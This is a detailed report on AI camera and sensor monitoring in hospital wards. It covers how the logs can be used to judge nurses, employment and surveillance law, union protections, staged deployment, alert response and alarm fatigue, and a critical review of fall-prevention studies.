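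At a hearing on 20 October 2026, lawyers for more than 70 bereaved families asked the inquiry to recommend suspending Oxevision across England. The chair, Baroness Kate Lampard, had said she would make interim recommendations if she found issues that might pose an urgent risk to patients, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Early Lampard findings could come within weeks* (2026). No decision had been reported by early December.

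## Observing staff: evaluation, trust and employment rules

The Oxevision cameras film nurses as well as patients, so recordings made to protect patients also show how staff worked. Some of the bereaved families' complaints are about staff muting alerts and staying away from bedrooms.

A log of when the patient was alone also shows when no staff were there. A count of helpers shows whether a nurse moved a patient without help when the care plan required two people. TRACER's record of how long clinicians touch the patient can be used to estimate their time at the bedside, and a resuscitation timeline shows how fast the team worked and which steps it left out. Researchers have already used recordings to compare experienced and recently qualified surgeons in Utrecht, and to compare staff with one another across knee replacements.

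Most of these systems do not identify individual staff, but a hospital can do so by matching the times in the log to the shift rota or location badge records, just as it can identify patients from the admission list.

### A nurse credited with seven of ten moves

In an invented example, a system detects 70% of the patient moves that nurses help with and credits each to the right nurse. One nurse helps with all ten moves in the week's care plans, and the log records seven. Seven is the most likely count for a nurse who helped with all ten, but the manager reads it as three omissions. The probability of a count of seven is 27% if the nurse helped with nine or ten moves and 20% if the nurse helped with eight, so the manager cannot tell from the log whether this nurse skipped any.

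Comparing nurses is no more reliable, because if two nurses each help with ten moves, their scores will differ by three or more about 22% of the time.

Collecting more data reduces only random error. Over a year of 500 moves, chance would usually change a nurse's score by less than four percentage points. But suppose one nurse mostly cares for patients who need three helpers, and the staff around the bed block the camera. The system might detect 60% of that nurse's moves and 75% of a colleague's, and so record 300 and 375 moves for the same work. With this many moves, the false difference would look reliable. This risk is realistic because the LDS Hospital system counted helpers least accurately when there were three.

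Taking names from the rota adds another error, because the nurse assigned to the patient gets the credit for work done by a colleague who came from the next room to help. Staff who learned this would have a reason to stop helping each other.

The total for a ward is much easier to use because a manager can correct it without knowing which moves the system missed, which is essential for judging a nurse. If the system logs 700 moves, and tests on that ward found that it detects 70% of moves, the true number is about 1,000, give or take 4%.

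### What nurses report

*AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals reported behavioural tracking. That term could cover badge readers and charting software as well as cameras, so the figure does not show how many nurses work under a camera. Judging how widely it applies would also require knowing the survey's sample and sponsor.

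Other surveys suggest that nurses distrust both AI software and the way hospitals introduce it. In a 2024 union survey reported by Advisory Board (2024), 60% of nurses did not trust their employer to put patient safety first when adopting AI. In the 2026 State of Nursing Survey, described in *Nurses Are Being Asked to Use AI Tools They Don't Trust*, 22% trusted AI tools to support safe care, 39% were unsure, and only 19% believed that nurses had a real say in choosing the tools. These questions covered AI in general, and a nurse might distrust a charting assistant but welcome a fall alarm.

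In *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report from the AI Now Institute, Wells and Park (2026) examine three tools in detail: Oxevision, the scheduling software Timpani, and AI charting in Epic's health records. They argue that hospitals are introducing AI hastily, and that nurses often have no guidance on who is responsible when a tool makes an error. The report opens with a fictional nurse, a composite of real nurses' experiences, who is interrupted on a night shift by a remote "virtual nurse" and sent to a patient at risk of falling.

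According to a Chinese news report, 格隆汇's *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026), the research consisted of eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses from six states and a workshop with about 60 nurses. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, a union that has campaigned against the way hospitals use AI. AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* describes collaboration with healthcare unions as part of the institute's method. Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how common the experiences are or to compare types of hospital. HCA Healthcare, which uses Timpani in more than 130 hospitals, objected that the views of 16 union members are not a measure of whether the software works, and said that it had saved nurse managers a lot of time.

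Sixteen nurses are too few to establish how often a tool fails, but they can describe kinds of failure that a technical test would miss. The failures they described included six consecutive shifts, ignored requests for leave and a severely understaffed intensive care shift. These all concern scheduling, so they are only indirect evidence about cameras.

Call centres offer a closer parallel to the risk of measuring bedside time. The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026) describes Kaiser Permanente nurses who answer patients' calls and say that monitoring puts speed and cost before quality. In KVIA's reprint of the story, *Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse* (2026), seven current and former nurses say that managers routinely criticise anyone who spends more than 15 minutes on a call. Seven accounts cannot show how common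 the practice is, but they describe how a measure of time can become a limit on care. Managers could use bedside minutes logged by a ward camera in the same way, or to criticise nurses for spending too little time there.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Why some nurses see AI as workplace 'surveillance'*, the Michigan Health & Hospital Association disagrees that AI is a workplace monitoring tool and says its members mainly use it to improve patient outcomes. That may be their intention, but the same records can also be used to monitor staff.

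### Trauma teams who review their own recordings

Trauma teams have worked with cameras for much longer and view them more favourably. *Under the Lens* (2023) analysed 146 anonymous surveys collected over eight months at a weekly conference where staff watched recordings of resuscitations. Overall, respondents found video review more educational than punitive. Nurses were the least apprehensive group, and junior trainees were more apprehensive than senior ones. Senior doctors rated the benefits lower than other respondents did.

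This evidence is also limited. Nurses completed only 13% of the surveys, about 19. Staff received a survey after each review, so one person may have answered several times, and 84% of respondents had attended a review before. Anyone who disliked the recordings enough to avoid the reviews would not have been surveyed.

Staff can find video review both useful and unpleasant. *Established Time Goals Can Increase the Efficiency of Trauma Resuscitation* cites research in which participants named anxiety as the main adverse effect of video review, although the vast majority valued it for education. In *Impact of the Neonatal Resuscitation Video Review program for neonatal staff*, staff told interviewers that recordings of babies who did badly could be harder to watch than the event itself. Others said the videos made them less afraid of the unknown. One nurse said seeing a recording beforehand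 would have made her "a lot less scared to go to deliveries".

The favourable results come from cases where clinicians watch the recording and discuss it with the people involved. Nurses who only receive a monthly score do not get the chance to explain, for example, that placing a line took four minutes because the patient was pulling away.

A video review programme set up for teaching may also lead to formal investigation. In *Development of a Video Recording and Review Process for Trauma Resuscitation*, a committee of senior doctors, nursing leaders and technicians records problems by staff group, from doctors to pharmacy, in a secure database. The committee can choose recordings for the monthly teaching conference or flag cases for the formal quality review that accreditation requires. This is reasonable because a hospital has to investigate serious errors, but staff should know about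 it before recording starts. *Improving Trauma Resuscitation Through Video Review* (2026), a literature review, lists resistance to perceived surveillance as a common barrier and concludes that video review must remain a tool for learning, not punishment.

### How observation changes behaviour

People often work differently when they know someone is observing them. *Who Is in the Room?* (2026), which discusses AI recording in children's emergency care, cites a pooled analysis in which people reported changing their behaviour in front of a camera, though less often than in front of a human observer. In studies of direct observation, doctors who noticed an effect described specific changes that mattered clinically.

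Self-reports probably miss some of the effect, because people do not always notice changes in their own behaviour. The change may also be an improvement, which is one reason to install the camera. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence for infection surveillance, risk stratification, and antimicrobial decision support*, included 39 studies, only one of them on staff monitoring. In that study, cameras and loudspeakers guided staff in washing their hands and putting on protective equipment, and infection rates fell over the same period. The study had no comparison group, so the fall could have had other causes.

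The effect is also a source of error for a model's developers. Video from the first weeks after installation may show unusually careful work, such as two people helping with a transfer that one nurse would normally manage. A model trained on that video may do worse once staff have stopped noticing the camera.

### Teamwork scores from movement

Some researchers want software to judge how well a team works together, which is harder than recognising what it does. Harari, Dias and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Analysis of Surgical Video Recordings to Assess Nontechnical Skills*, studied 30 heart operations at a Boston teaching hospital. Three trained raters watched the stage, 7.8 minutes long on average, in which the team takes the patient off the heart-lung machine. They scored the whole team from 1 to 4 on 12 items covering awareness of the situation, decisions, communication and leadership.

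Software located each person's neck in video from one wall camera and calculated how far the neck moved between frames. The researchers averaged these movements over the team and compared the average with the ratings.

| Movement of the team | Correlation with the teamwork rating |
|---|---|
| Total distance travelled | 0.51 |
| Acceleration | 0.48 |
| Irregularity (entropy) | −0.52 |
| Average movement between frames | −0.21, not significant |
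| Variation in speed | −0.23, not significant |

Teams that moved further, changed speed more sharply and moved in more regular patterns received higher ratings. With 30 operations, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.51 runs from about 0.18 to 0.74, so the link could be weak or strong. This range is too narrow because the operations were not independent. The 30 teams drew on only 26 people in the four main roles, including three surgeons, so the results may partly reflect the habits of a few individuals.

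The ratings are the greater weakness. The intraclass correlation between the three raters was 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement. In theory, even a perfect measure of teamwork should correlate with such a noisy score at no more than the square root of the score's reliability, about 0.26 here. The reported correlations are about twice that, so either chance inflated them or the agreement figure is too low. Agreement rose to 0.34 with two raters, which is still poor. Harari and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to the raters' different training.

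Teams that spent longer on this stage also received better ratings (a correlation of 0.47). Total distance grows with time, so longer recordings may explain some of its link with teamwork. The software also measured movement across the whole operation, including breaks and staff changes, whereas the raters judged only a few minutes.

None of this supports scoring individuals. The researchers rated whole teams and averaged movement across everyone in the room. They measured distance in pixels, so the same step measures as longer near the camera. A perfusionist who sits at the heart-lung machine will also move less than a circulating nurse, however well they communicate. Staff who knew that movement raised their score could walk about more. Harari and colleagues present the method as exploratory and as a supplement to existing assessment. The participants consented and knew that the researchers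 were assessing their movements and teamwork, which may not be true of staff on an ordinary ward.

Other sensors could allow further inferences about staff. In *VoxCare* (2026), hospital staff wore audio sensors so that researchers could look for links between how they communicated at work and their questionnaire answers on anxiety and job behaviour. Of the 356 people who enrolled, 255 wore the sensor for at least five shifts. This was voluntary research, but an employer could want to find the same links for a different purpose.

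### Recordings as evidence in court

Fear of lawsuits is a common reason for not recording at all. In US civil cases, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other before trial (discovery), and a video of a failed resuscitation would be useful to a family's lawyer. Most states have peer-review laws that protect some internal reviews of care from disclosure so that clinicians can discuss errors frankly.

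*Trauma video review through the legal lens* (2024) found only two court cases that explicitly mentioned trauma video review, and state statutes protected the video in both. It concludes that protection is most likely when a hospital makes the recordings directly for quality assurance and peer review, and that the benefits of recording outweigh the legal risks. Two cases are weak evidence for these conclusions, especially as the statutes differ between states.

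A continuous ward system will probably have weaker peer-review protection. If nurses act on its alerts and the hospital uses the log for staffing or billing, a lawyer can argue that the log is an ordinary business or care record. State protection does not always apply in federal court. Several federal appeals courts have refused to recognise a peer-review privilege in discrimination cases, so a surgeon who sues a hospital for discriminatory dismissal might obtain recordings of colleagues for comparison.

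Most of the case law on hospital video concerns spoliation, the destruction of evidence. If a hospital deletes a recording it had a duty to keep, the court may let the jury assume the recording would have harmed the hospital's case. A fixed deletion period, such as Utrecht's 14 days, is usually defensible if the hospital applies it to every recording. But the hospital must suspend deletion once it can expect a lawsuit, for example after a patient has fallen and broken a hip. Courts have relied on peer-review statutes when declining to allow the assumption.

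If a hospital deletes the video but keeps the model's log, nobody can check the log against what happened. For example, if the log credits a nurse with only seven of ten moves, nobody can show that the other three took place. The hospital should either delete both or stop using the log against anyone once the video is gone. In the European Union, the GDPR also lets staff request a copy of the personal data their employer holds about them, which would normally include log entries linked to their name.

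### Employment law

Few employment rules were written with ward cameras in mind, but several apply to them.

| Rule | In force | What it means for a hospital camera |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: ban on inferring emotions at work | Since 2 February 2025 | No estimates of staff mood from faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons |
| EU AI Act: duties for systems that evaluate workers | Originally due on 2 August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest | Inform staff and their representatives first, assign trained people to oversee the system and keep its logs for at least six months |
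| Connecticut: electronic monitoring | Yes | Prior written notice, with cameras expressly included |
| Illinois: biometric privacy | Since 2008 | Written consent before collecting face geometry, with an exception for some healthcare uses |
| Illinois: AI in employment decisions | Since 1 January 2026 | Notice when AI is used in decisions such as discipline or promotion, and no discriminatory effect |

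The European ban on inferring emotions at work does not cover physical states such as pain or fatigue. It applies to workers, so a model may look for distress in a patient's face but should not do so in a nurse's. A tool that estimated a nurse's anxiety from voice recordings would probably break the rule. Under the Commission's guidelines, the medical and safety exception is narrow and does not cover general monitoring of stress at work.

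The duties for evaluation systems apply according to a system's intended purpose. A camera sold to log patients' transfers is not covered merely because it also records nurses. If the hospital starts using the log to assess nurses, it changes that purpose and can take on the provider's much heavier duties, such as risk management and technical documentation. Even if the later date applies, a hospital that buys a system now will probably still be using it when the duties begin.

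Staff consent is seldom a sound legal basis for video monitoring in Europe, because employees who fear the consequences of refusing cannot consent freely. A hospital normally has to rely on another ground under the GDPR and show that the monitoring is proportionate.

The United States has no general federal law against filming employees at work, and state laws leave gaps. New York requires employers to give notice when they monitor phone calls, email and internet use, but this rule does not clearly cover a camera on a ward. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the healthcare exception in the state's biometric privacy law could cover the fingerprints that nurses scan to open medicine cabinets. A hospital could make a similar argument for face data from a patient-safety camera.

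### Union agreements

Union contracts can fill some of these gaps. US labour law requires most private employers to bargain with a union over changes to working conditions, and the National Labor Relations Board ruled in 1997 that this duty covers hidden cameras at work. In Germany, an employer with a works council (a body elected to represent staff) cannot introduce technology that monitors staff behaviour or performance without the council's agreement or an arbitration decision.

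According to Becker's Hospital Review, some US nurses have negotiated a right to be told when their hospital introduces AI, and nurses at 17 HCA hospitals have secured contractual protections. A union representative said hospitals do not always give the agreed notice. Notice also has limited value if the contract does not cover what the hospital may do with the data.

Unions disagree about how far to resist. In its response to a US government consultation on automated surveillance, National Nurses United (2023) rejected the idea that ambient monitoring of patients can replace in-person care and called care models built on it inferior to hospital care. The union does not rule out AI that helps its members, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, but most other US unions are less adversarial and mainly ask for workers to be involved in introducing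 it. Both positions leave room for an agreement on cameras, provided that hospitals do not use them as a reason to employ fewer nurses.

### Safeguards that staff can check

Staff have little reason to trust a promise not to misuse recordings if they cannot tell whether managers are keeping it. Each safeguard therefore needs a test that someone outside management can carry out.

| Safeguard | Test |
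|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Compare the written list of what the system records with an export of one day's log |
| No disciplinary use | Review the access records each quarter for every request from managers or human resources |
| Group-level output | Give a staff representative a week's reports and the rota, and see whether they can work out one nurse's figures |
| Staff seats in oversight | Check the minutes for proposals that staff members delayed, changed or refused |

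The statement of purpose should reach everyone who works in the room, including agency nurses and students. One children's trauma centre, described in *Improving pediatric trauma care at a level 1 pediatric trauma center*, put up signs in the trauma bay explaining the recording and its use for quality improvement. Signs help but do not bind managers, so the same wording should also appear in hospital policy or the union contract.

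An absolute ban on disciplinary use would be hard to defend, because a hospital that sees someone hit a patient on video has to act. The policy can list the exceptions, such as suspected abuse, and require a named person to authorise each one. Because no case should rest on a model's label alone, a person should then watch the original video, and the employee should see it and have a chance to respond.

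Reports for groups can still expose individuals. If only two nurses work nights on a small unit, each can subtract their own moves from the total to find the other's, and a manager can infer one nurse's figure from a month when the other was on leave. The hospital could withhold any figure based on fewer than, say, ten staff and combine shifts until the group is large enough. Never storing names or badge numbers also helps, because a manager would then have to match the log to the rota by hand, and the access records would show who had opened the log.

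An oversight committee needs people who know the clinical work as well as people who know the software. In *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), the chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise said that a hospital redesigning emergency triage should involve a triage nurse as well as a specialist in clinical computing. He was also concerned about where recorded conversations are kept and what counts as small talk. For a ward camera, the equivalent of the triage nurse would be a bedside nurse from the unit, preferably one who works nights, when detection may be less accurate. The committee should see the system's error rates for staff as well as patients, and nobody should use the log for a new purpose without its agreement.

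## Running the system live and finding out whether patients benefit

A system can pass its acceptance test and have the staff's agreement, yet still not benefit patients. An alert about a patient getting out of bed prevents a fall only if it comes early enough and someone is free to respond. Most of the evidence on whether room monitoring benefits patients comes from fall prevention, its most widely deployed use.

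### From a silent trial to full use

The first live step is a silent trial, in which staff do not see the model's output. It can show how long alerts take to arrive and how often a camera drops off the network, which an acceptance test on stored video cannot. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that silent trials vary widely and that no formal guidance exists on running them. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* lists measurements that also suit a camera system, including delay, missing data, accuracy in subgroups and how often the model is used on patients it was not designed for.

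Hospitals have run silent trials of other kinds of software. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a trial at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London in which researchers hid a model's predictions of length of stay from clinicians for six months, covering 1,052 admissions, and assessed its accuracy each month. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers used a silent trial to choose the software's settings and prepare its NHS safety documentation.

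Testing a camera system in a silent trial raises an ethical problem that testing a length-of-stay model does not, because the system might record a patient lying on the floor for an hour while nobody comes. The hospital should decide beforehand whether alerts about such events will reach staff from the first day.

The next step is limited use on one ward. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot with human approval and a tested fallback before full deployment. The durations and limits in this table are examples that a hospital would adjust.

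| Stage | Who receives alerts | What to log | Reason to stop or go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial, at least a month | A reviewer, the next day | Time and bed of each alert, delay, hours without a usable picture, all reported falls | More missed exits or false detections than the acceptance test allowed |
| Limited use, one ward for three months | The patient's nurse and a named deputy, with all existing precautions still in place | The same, plus who came, how soon and what they found | Staff leave more than one alert in ten unanswered, or nobody notices an outage |
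| Full use, adding one ward at a time | The same arrangement on each ward | The same, plus injuries and staff time spent on alerts | Either of the reasons above, or a software update that fails its retest |

Falls are too rare to base a stopping rule on. At the fall rate before cameras were installed in the South Korean study by Lee and colleagues, a full 38-bed ward would have one or two falls a month. Four or more in a month would happen by chance about once every 16 months, so one bad month is weak evidence of a problem with the system. Unanswered alerts and outages happen often enough to reveal a problem within weeks.

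### Who answers an alert, and how soon

Gabriel, Rehani and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure-Normalized Bed and Chair Fall Rates via Continuous AI Monitoring*, timed ten falls by patients who had just left their beds and found a median of 18 seconds between leaving the bed and falling. Danial, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based patient monitoring for fall prevention in stroke patients*, found that staff in a Malaysian stroke unit took a median of 21 seconds to respond to an alert, and more than 75 seconds for a quarter of the responses. An alert sent as the patient leaves the bed will therefore often come too late to prevent the fall.

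Some systems try to predict bed exits. *Watching without walls*, a review of remote monitoring for falls (Harerimana and Mchunu, 2026), reports that one depth-camera system gave a median warning of about 28 seconds before an unattended bed exit. Adding the 18 seconds gives staff about 46 seconds, which is enough for a typical response in the Malaysian unit but not for the slowest quarter of responses.

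Speaking to the patient can gain time. A remote technician, who may watch up to 15 patients at once, can talk to them through a speaker, and in one programme the average response time was 3.5 seconds. Emory Healthcare's device plays a message that help is on the way while it alerts staff, according to the founder of the company that makes it, as reported by Health Data Management. A recorded message may do little for a patient with delirium who doesn't understand it.

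Staff also need to be free to respond to warnings. Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues (2026), in *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium*, studied two kinds of bed-exit alarm in a 12-bed Swiss delirium unit. The better one, a ceiling radar, produced 9.8 warnings per patient per day, and nurses spent an average of 28 minutes per patient per day in the room after warnings. With all 12 beds full, that would mean a warning every 12 minutes and 5.6 hours of nursing time a day, although some of that time went on help the patients needed anyway. If warnings came at random, there would be about a one-in-five chance that another would arrive while a nurse was dealing with the first.

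Each alert therefore needs a named nurse and a deputy who receives it if the nurse has not reached the room within, say, 15 seconds. The ward also needs to decide which patient comes first when two alerts arrive together. Without this, many alerts go unanswered. Harerimana and Mchunu cite a figure of 50.9% for alerts attended when no dedicated observer was watching.

### False alarms and alarm fatigue

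Bed exits take up so little of the day that even a detector with high specificity can produce mostly false alerts. The depth-camera system that Harerimana and Mchunu describe detected over 97% of exits, but only 56% to 59% of its alerts were correct at first, and this later rose above 70%.

An alert can be correct and still waste a nurse's time, for example when a colleague is already helping the patient. *Nurses' Experience Implementing an Automated Video Monitoring System* describes software that alerts staff only when the patient is trying to get up without help. The Malaysian system adjusts its alerts to the patient's risk. It alerts staff when a high-risk patient sits up, but for a low-risk patient it alerts them mainly after a fall or a long absence from bed at night. This reduces the number of alerts but depends on an accurate risk assessment, and the only patient who fell while monitored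 was rated at moderate risk.

ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, warns in *Beyond the Bundle* that staff tune out alarms that are too sensitive. *Nurse-led fall prevention programs in acute care settings* summarises a study on a British ward where technical problems, too few staff and heavy workloads kept nurses from responding to pressure-sensor alarms as intended. Some nurses considered the alarms a waste of clinical time. If nurses respond to only half the alerts, a system that detects every exit is no better than one that detects half of them and gets a response each time.

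The log should therefore record what staff found when they arrived. If most alerts led to no action, the ward can raise the threshold or monitor fewer patients. A higher threshold will miss more real exits, so the ward should first check how many on its own stored recordings.

### Missed events and a system that has gone quiet

In a test on 31 sequences, the LookDeep software missed about one fall in four, although every fall it reported was real. A nurse who sees only correct alarms may come to assume that the software catches every fall.

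In an invented example, nurses' routine checks alone stop 30 of every 100 unsafe bed exits, and camera alerts alone let staff stop 40. If the nurses keep up their checks and the two methods work independently, staff will stop 58. If the nurses give up the checks because they rely on the camera, staff will stop 40. If the camera then fails without anyone noticing, they will stop none, whereas the checks alone would have stopped 30.

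A system that raises few alarms is less disruptive, but its failures are harder to notice, because silence can mean that everyone is asleep or that the system has stopped working. On the Swiss unit, with a warning every 12 minutes, an hour of silence would be unusual enough to investigate. But *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* describes a sensor that gave 0.3 alarms per patient per day. Twelve such patients would produce fewer than four alarms a day, so an hour without one would be normal.

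The software should send a signal every minute to confirm that each camera is working, and the screen should show "not monitored" when the signal stops. A camera pointing at the wall can still send this signal, so the software also has to check that it can find the bed. Once a shift, someone can sit on an empty bed and see whether the alert arrives.

ECRI's *Striking the Right Balance* lists blind spots and network failures among the hazards of video monitoring, and advises hospitals to plan how staff will respond to alerts before they install anything. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026* reports that poor preparation for a "digital darkness" event ranked second. Each monitored patient needs a written fallback, such as a check every 15 minutes or a person in the room. The ward should rehearse switching to these fallbacks, because an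 outage affects every patient at once and there may not be enough staff for the extra checks.

### The South Korean study

Lee and colleagues compared admissions to a cancer and blood-disease ward in Chuncheon before and after the cameras were introduced. They matched 3,002 admissions from 2020 and 2021 with 3,002 from 2023 and 2024 by age, sex, number of diagnoses and length of stay. There were 20 falls before the cameras and 17 after, or 1.286 and 1.017 per 1,000 patient-days. The 21% reduction in the rate was not statistically significant.

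The odds ratio for a fall with the cameras was 0.823 (95% interval 0.445 to 1.617) before adjustment and 1.476 (0.649 to 3.596) after adjustment for fall-risk score, body mass index and age. The adjusted result is compatible with anything from a cut of about a third in the odds of a fall to more than a tripling.

Oddly, adjustment made the cameras look worse. The later group included 140 admissions with a high fall-risk score, compared with 36 in the earlier group, so allowing for risk should have made the cameras look better. Missing data probably explain this. Many admissions had no risk score, and 13 of the 37 falls occurred among them, so the adjusted figure is based on only 24 falls.

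The cameras also had little opportunity to prevent falls. They sent an alert when a patient was lying or sitting on the floor, squatting, or bending at the waist. Patients are usually on the floor because they have already fallen. Squatting or bending may precede a fall, but the system had no alert for a patient sitting up or swinging their legs out of bed. It could bring help sooner after a fall, which might reduce the harm. There were six injuries with the cameras and four without, too few to show whether it did, and the researchers had no data on how quickly nurses responded.

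Other features of the study could bias the result in either direction. The earlier period coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic, when hospitals restricted visits. Lee and colleagues counted falls from incident reports, and cameras can reveal falls that would otherwise go unreported, which would make the system look worse. The ward generally did not admit patients with severe cognitive impairment, who are among those most likely to fall. One of the researchers works for GeomexSoft, which makes the system.

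### How many patients a study needs

To find out how large a conclusive study would be, researchers need the fall rate without the system (*r*₁), the rate they hope to reach (*r*₂) and a formula for the patient-days in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*r*₁ + *r*₂) / (*r*₁ − *r*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the reduction if it is real. For a 20% reduction from the Chuncheon rate, *r*₁ is 0.001286 and *r*₂ is 0.001029 falls per patient-day. Each group would need about 274,000 patient-days, compared with about 16,000 in the study. The eight monitored rooms have 38 beds, so they would take about 20 years to supply one group even if they were always full. With 16,000 patient-days, the study could reliably detect only reductions of about 70% or more.

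The number needed depends mostly on how common the event is:

| Event | Rate per 1,000 patient-days | Patient-days per group to detect a 20% reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Falls with injury, Chuncheon | 0.257 | 1.4 million |
| All falls in patients' rooms, Chuncheon | 1.286 | 274,000 |
| All falls, typical hospital | 4 | 88,000 |
| Bed-exit falls with floor mats, Swiss delirium unit | 22.6 | 16,000 |

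A study of high-risk patients can therefore be far smaller. Randomising whole wards would need more patients than the table shows, because patients on a ward share the same staff and routines.

Falls that cause injury matter most to patients. ECRI's *Empowering Healthcare Teams to Prevent Fall-Related Harm and Protect Patients* reports that Medicare began collecting a measure of moderate and major fall injuries in January 2026. Many US hospitals must report it from 2027, and the results will affect their payments. But a single hospital will have too few of these injuries to judge a camera system by this measure.

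### Studies that report fewer falls

Emory Healthcare (2025), the best-known recent example, planned in March 2025 to install the VirtuSense system in eight units and to expand in 2026 if the first results were good. Health Data Management reported in November 2026 that Emory had extended fall alerts to five more hospitals, after its nursing and digital teams recorded fewer falls and fewer falls with injury in one pilot unit. The system uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, rather than an ordinary camera. The article gives no fall figures, and the comparison appears to be with the unit's own past. The hospital also changed how staff worked with the alerts, so the sensor may not account for all of the improvement.

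The larger figure, LookDeep's 70% cut in falls, appears in the description of Pennic's article on the company's sale, with no information on who measured it or what the comparison was. The published LookDeep studies do not compare falls with and without the system.

In a 2026 study, Gabriel and colleagues estimated 17.8 falls per 1,000 hours in a chair and 4.3 per 1,000 hours in bed. After adjustment, the rate was 2.35 times as high in a chair, but the interval ran from 0.87 to 6.33, so the difference could be due to chance. Patients who sit out of bed may also be more likely to try to walk.

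The hourly rates are much too high to apply to a whole ward, because the researchers calculated them from the 42 monitors that had recorded a fall and left out the 3,938 eligible ones that had not. At 4.3 falls per 1,000 hours, a patient who stayed in bed would fall about once every ten days. Forty falls over all 292,914 monitored hours come to about 3.3 per 1,000 patient-days, which is ordinary for a hospital. The study's most practical finding is that six of seven falls directly from a chair, in a separate set of recordings, involved a badly positioned footrest, which staff can check before leaving the room without needing an alert.

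The most favourable camera study comes from Bergamo, Italy. *Prevention of falls in hospitalized patients* (Gervasi, Perego and colleagues, 2025) reports five falls among monitored patients and 15 among unmonitored patients on the same wards over three months. The unadjusted rate was 57% lower with monitoring, and the adjusted rate was 79% lower, with an interval from 62% to 88%. That interval is implausibly narrow for 20 falls. The paper also gives two intervals for the 57% reduction. One includes no effect. The other is much narrower and comes from a statistical model that rescales the uncertainty, which can shrink it when events are rare. The adjusted model also estimated ten effects from the 20 falls.

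The direction of the result is still encouraging, because nurses had put more of the high-risk patients in monitored beds. The system sent an alert when a patient moved their legs out of bed, much earlier than the system in Chuncheon did. All five monitored patients who fell had triggered alerts, but the nurses could not reach them in time, so more accurate software would not have prevented these falls.

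Danial and colleagues report an 83% reduction in falls in Malaysia, which is misleading. They compared one fall among 30 monitored patients with six in the whole unit the year before. The unit admitted 737 patients in 2024. If it admitted a similar number in 2023, under 1% of its patients fell that year, compared with 3.3% of the monitored patients. The monitored patients were at high risk, so the higher rate does not mean that the system caused falls, but the study cannot support a claim that it reduced them.

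Eichenbrenner and colleagues counted falls most carefully, checking suspected falls on thermal recordings as well as in the hospital's records. Patients went to a room with either the radar or a pressure mat beside the bed, depending on which room was free. There were about 12 bed-exit falls with the radar and 17 with the mat, or 11.5 and 22.6 per 1,000 patient-days. The small numbers leave wide uncertainty, and the unit had helped to develop the radar. More importantly, the study compared the radar with another alarm. If mats do not prevent falls, or cause some because patients trip over them, a lower fall rate than with mats is only a modest achievement.

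The thermal recordings may also explain why the unit's overall rate of 27.2 falls per 1,000 patient-days was far above the 1.5 to 7.5 that the researchers cite from incident reports in Finland and Australia. Delirium raises the risk of falling, but incident reports probably also miss many falls. A hospital that starts counting falls from video will probably record a higher rate, which would not be comparable with its old figure.

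| Evidence | Who measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | University and hospital researchers, one vendor employee | The same ward before the cameras |
| Emory pilot | The hospital's nursing and digital teams | Apparently the same unit earlier |
| LookDeep's 70% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Gabriel and colleagues, 2026 | LookDeep employees | Time in bed with time in a chair |
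| Gervasi and colleagues | The hospital and a research institute | Unmonitored patients on the same wards |
| Danial and colleagues | The hospital and the manufacturer | The whole unit a year earlier |
| Eichenbrenner and colleagues | The hospital that helped develop the radar | Rooms with pressure mats |

### Falls that no camera could have prevented

Most hospital falls happen when patients move to, from or around the bed, according to *Using a Medical Intranet of Things System to Prevent Bed Falls* (Balaguera, Wise and colleagues, 2017). But 20 of the 49 falls on the Swiss unit occurred elsewhere, mainly in bathrooms, corridors and the dining area, where neither alarm applied. If a system prevented half of the bed-exit falls on such a unit, total falls would drop by only about 30%.

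Many patients who fall are not being monitored. Harerimana and Mchunu describe one health system in which 90% of the patients who fell without assistance had qualified for monitoring but were not receiving it. Hospitals often have too few cameras, so moving the available ones to the patients who most need them may prevent more falls than improving the model.

### Randomised trials

No randomised trial of automatic camera alerts for falls appears to have been published. Harerimana and Mchunu found 25 studies of remote monitoring up to July 2026, none of them randomised. Only two had a comparison group observed at the same time, and 17 relied on people watching screens for detection. Most of the 22 studies that reported falls found fewer, with significant reductions of 25% to 79%, but injuries decreased significantly in only four of the ten that measured them. Hospitals are also less likely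 to publish their results if falls did not decrease.

Massachusetts General Hospital has run a study with a better comparison. According to Syfrah (2024), which reproduces the study's registry entry, one unit used the Inspiren camera, one used an algorithm that reads patients' records, one used both and one used neither. The study ended in September 2025, and the entry, last updated in May 2026, shows no results. The hospital did not assign the units at random. With only one unit for each approach, a new head nurse on one unit could affect falls as much as the camera.

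Randomised trials of older alarms that detect a patient leaving a bed or chair have had discouraging results. *The Effectiveness of a Wireless Modular Bed Absence Sensor Device* cites a trial by Shorr and colleagues that randomised hospital units to an intervention to increase the use of bed alarms. Alarm use rose, but there was no significant effect on falls or injuries. *Preventing Patient Falls Overnight Using Video Monitoring* cites trials in the United States and Britain with the same result, and Stephen and colleagues mention a more recent one. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of clinical trials* pooled trials in older patients and found a 20% higher risk of falling with bed and chair sensors.

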